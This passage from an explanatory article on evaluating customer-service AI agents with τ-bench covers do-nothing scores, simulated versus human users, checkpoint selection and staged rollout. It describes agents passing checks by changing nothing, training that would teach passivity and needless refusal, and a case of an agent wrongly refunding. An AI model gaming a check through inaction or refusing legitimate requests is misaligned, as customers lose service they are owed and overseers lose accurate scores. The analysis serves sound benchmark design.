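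The do-nothing result also makes ordinary scores hard to interpret. HAL, a Princeton project that compares agents, lists 13 agents on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks. Four scored below 38%. The highest score was 58.8%. That agent could have passed as few as 34% of the tasks that require a change, if it passed every refusal task, or as many as 95%, if it passed none.

### What training on this check would teach

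Suppose a weak agent trains with GRPO on 100 tasks in the same proportions, with eight attempts at each. It succeeds 5% of the time on the 62 tasks that require a change, and gives in to the customer half the time on the 38 that require a refusal.

About two thirds of the groups of attempts on the first 62 tasks contain no success, so the agent would learn from only about 21 of those groups. Nearly all of the 38 refusal tasks produce a mixture of successes and failures, and training on each would make the agent more likely to change nothing. Early in training, the agent would therefore learn mainly to do less. Zhu and colleagues used a scripted agent and did not train an agent to test this prediction.

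A stronger agent would learn more from the tasks that require a change, so it might never become passive. But this reward is never higher for a clear explanation of the airline's rules than for silence or an immediate transfer to a human. This fault is present from the first training step, whereas over-optimisation of a reward model appears only after enough training.

A shop can lower the score an agent gets for doing nothing by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that its policy allows. If the refund limit is 30 days, one customer could ask on day 29 and another on day 31. An agent that does nothing passes only the day 31 task, and an agent has to check the date to pass both. The shop could also require the agent to give the correct reason for a refusal, as ThinkingBox does for some final messages.

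### What later versions corrected

According to Princeton HAL, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks also have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictions with company policy and ambiguous descriptions. Training on a wrong answer key would teach the agent to make the wrong change. The project now offers a version that leaves out those tasks, but scores on the remaining 26 are noisier. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 10 points with 26 tasks, compared with 7 points with 50.

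Sierra corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks in the March 2026 release, using many fixes from an Amazon audit called τ²-Bench Verified. The changes removed wrong expected actions and ambiguities, and tightened the scoring criteria.

An agent can still pass a task by doing nothing. In one task on OpenRouter's leaderboard, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket after the 24-hour limit. According to the task file, the agent should refuse, but no program or judge checks whether it does, so the agent passes if the database is unchanged.

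Contamination can inflate the score of a prompted agent as well as a trained one. In December 2025, Princeton's HAL project removed all its *TAU-bench Airline* results for an agent with worked examples in its prompt, because some of the examples were test tasks. A company that compares training with prompting has to keep its test tasks out of both the training data and the prompts.

### Replacing the simulated user with people

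In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 original tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models simulating the customers instead. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most general-purpose models as the user it did better, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. People write quite differently from a typical simulated user:

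| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. Playing the customer, GPT-4o gave a name and postcode in a full sentence, wrote that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. A person playing the same customer typed only a name and postcode, later answered "I am not sure", and took eight turns.

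Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The simulator became less polite, as intended, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. A simulator that is harder for the agent isn't necessarily more realistic either. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or people than with real people, probably because those models couldn't follow the task instructions well.

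For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to take the simulated user's place in 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated user to those it had completed all five times. Its average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated user, and it was 45.2% with people in the US.

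The averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with 39.0%. Luck probably explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. It is a less obvious explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

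The agent's success rate also varied by dialect. It was 50.6% on tasks given to speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% on those given to speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between the four countries were not statistically significant. A company that tests with one simulated user would miss a gap like the one between dialects.

Changing the simulated user can change an agent's score as much as training it does. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is about as large as the gain from GRPO on ThinkingBox, so scores from different simulators shouldn't be compared directly.

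Neither study shows whether real customers would rank agents differently, because each tested only one agent with people. The ranking would stay the same if a simulator raised every agent's score equally, but an agent trained with cooperative simulated customers may gain more from being tested with one than a prompted agent does. In the sales experiments by Su and colleagues, rankings changed with the simulated buyer, which is another reason not to assume that simulated rankings hold with real customers.

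### When customers disagree with the check

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated efficiency, smoothness and other qualities almost the same whether or not the conversation had passed.

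Some of these disagreements may come from faults in the check, such as accepting only one way of writing a number. But a customer has good reason to call a conversation a success after getting a forbidden refund, and may call it a failure after a correct refusal, so customers' opinions can't replace the database check. The participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake. Still, with this much disagreement, a team can't assume that a higher benchmark score means happier customers.

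### Does training survive a change of conditions?

The best evidence of transfer still comes from the GRPO training by Li and colleagues, which raised scores by nine points in unfamiliar business domains, and the CoreCraft experiment, which raised them by about seven points on τ²-bench's retail tasks.

Yi and Song (2026) report a larger gain from a narrower test in *HARNESSMDP*. They left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a small controller to choose the agent's next type of step, such as calling a tool, checking a result or submitting an answer. The controller learned from recorded attempts, with more weight on the better ones, and without PPO or GRPO. After training on 16 adapted τ-bench shop tasks, it raised the original agent's average score on 20 held-out tasks by 18.2 points.

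The new tasks make it less likely that the controller had memorised answers. But Yi and Song replaced τ-bench's official check with their own scorer, which they also used for the training reward. If that scorer favoured a certain kind of answer regardless of quality, the controller could have learned to give such answers and scored higher on the test as a result. A second scorer, or the official check, would help rule this out.

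Jin and colleagues tested a change of rules directly, though in a card game rather than a business task. Their models learned to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The table shows success under the changed rules:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
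| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Success under the original rules kept rising throughout SFT, so testing only with those rules would not have revealed the decline under the changed rules. PPO reversed most of that decline but somewhat lowered success under the original rules. Neither model did better under the changed rules after PPO than at its best point during SFT, so stopping SFT earlier would have worked at least as well for those rules. When SFT went on for too long, PPO could no longer fully reverse the decline.

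An online shop can run a similar test by changing the refund limit from 30 days to 14 in the policy it gives the agent. If the agent still refunds a lamp on day 20, it has learned the old limit instead of how to read the policy.

The shop should also test its untrained agent under any such change, because prompted agents are fragile too. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* page measures how well agents maintain their accuracy when conditions change. On a scale where 1 means no loss, the median scores of the 13 agents were 0.98 when tools failed, 1.00 when the structure of the input changed, and 0.89 when the prompt was reworded. A trained agent that loses a tenth of its accuracy when the wording changes may therefore be no more fragile than a typical prompted one.

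### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

A benchmark with sound tasks can still overstate a gain if a team uses it to choose between versions. For an agent with a true success rate $p$, the standard error of one run on $n$ independent tasks is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Suppose a team saves 20 equally good checkpoints during training and tests each one once. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring checkpoint will appear to succeed about 63% of the time, even though training has not improved the agent.

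Real checkpoints from the same run tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is $\rho$, the expected excess in the best score is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 checkpoints, $m_k$ is 1.87.

Suppose every checkpoint always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails another 20, and has an even chance of passing each of the remaining 10. Only those 10 tasks can change how the checkpoints rank. The scores then vary by just 3.2 points between runs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

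| Checkpoints tested | Excess with independent errors | Excess with correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 8.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 10.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 15.9 points | 7.1 points |

An excess of 5.9 points could still be mistaken for the effect of successful training. The same problem arises when a team tries 20 prompts, or 20 settings for the KL penalty, and reports the best result. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is sensible, since some will really be better than others, but it is a mistake to report the same score that was used to choose it.

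A fresh test set removes this bias, because luck that helped the checkpoint score best doesn't carry over to new tasks. If the team picks another checkpoint after seeing the result, it needs another fresh set.

A fair score can still be imprecise. If two agents each succeed about half the time and their results are independent, each needs about 800 attempts for a five-percentage-point difference to equal two standard errors. Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the number needed, because hard tasks lower both scores.

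### Telling a real gain from a fitted one

The first check for overfitting is to test the agent on new tasks. A shop can use tickets that arrived after training ended, leaving out follow-ups from customers whose earlier messages were in the training data. A generator like the one for τ²-bench's telecom tasks can supply more, but tasks from the same generator may share patterns, so some should come from people who didn't build the training set. Benchmark publishers can also keep tasks secret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis added a business-workflow benchmark with a private test set to its index of model capabilities.

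The shop should then repeat the test with a second simulated user and compare the gains rather than the raw scores, because changing the simulator shifts every agent's score. Suppose the untrained agent scores 50% and the trained agent 62% with the simulator used in training, but they score 54% and 57% with a new one. The gain falls from 12 points to 3, so most of it depended on the training simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend also having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, to see whether the ranking of agents holds.

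Repeated runs show how much of a result is chance. On the forbidden cancellation in OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund. In the example with 10 uncertain tasks, four attempts per task would halve the variation between runs, from 3.2 points to 1.6. Extra attempts would not reduce the variation that comes from which 50 tasks happen to be in the set, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Reducing that requires more tasks.

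If the gain holds in these tests, the shop can release the agent in stages. It might start with 1% of conversations, randomly assign customers to the old or new version, and have staff review every refund. If reviewers find no wrongful refunds in 300 conversations, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 conversations without a wrongful refund, so it should keep requiring staff approval for large refunds until the agent has handled at least that many conversations.
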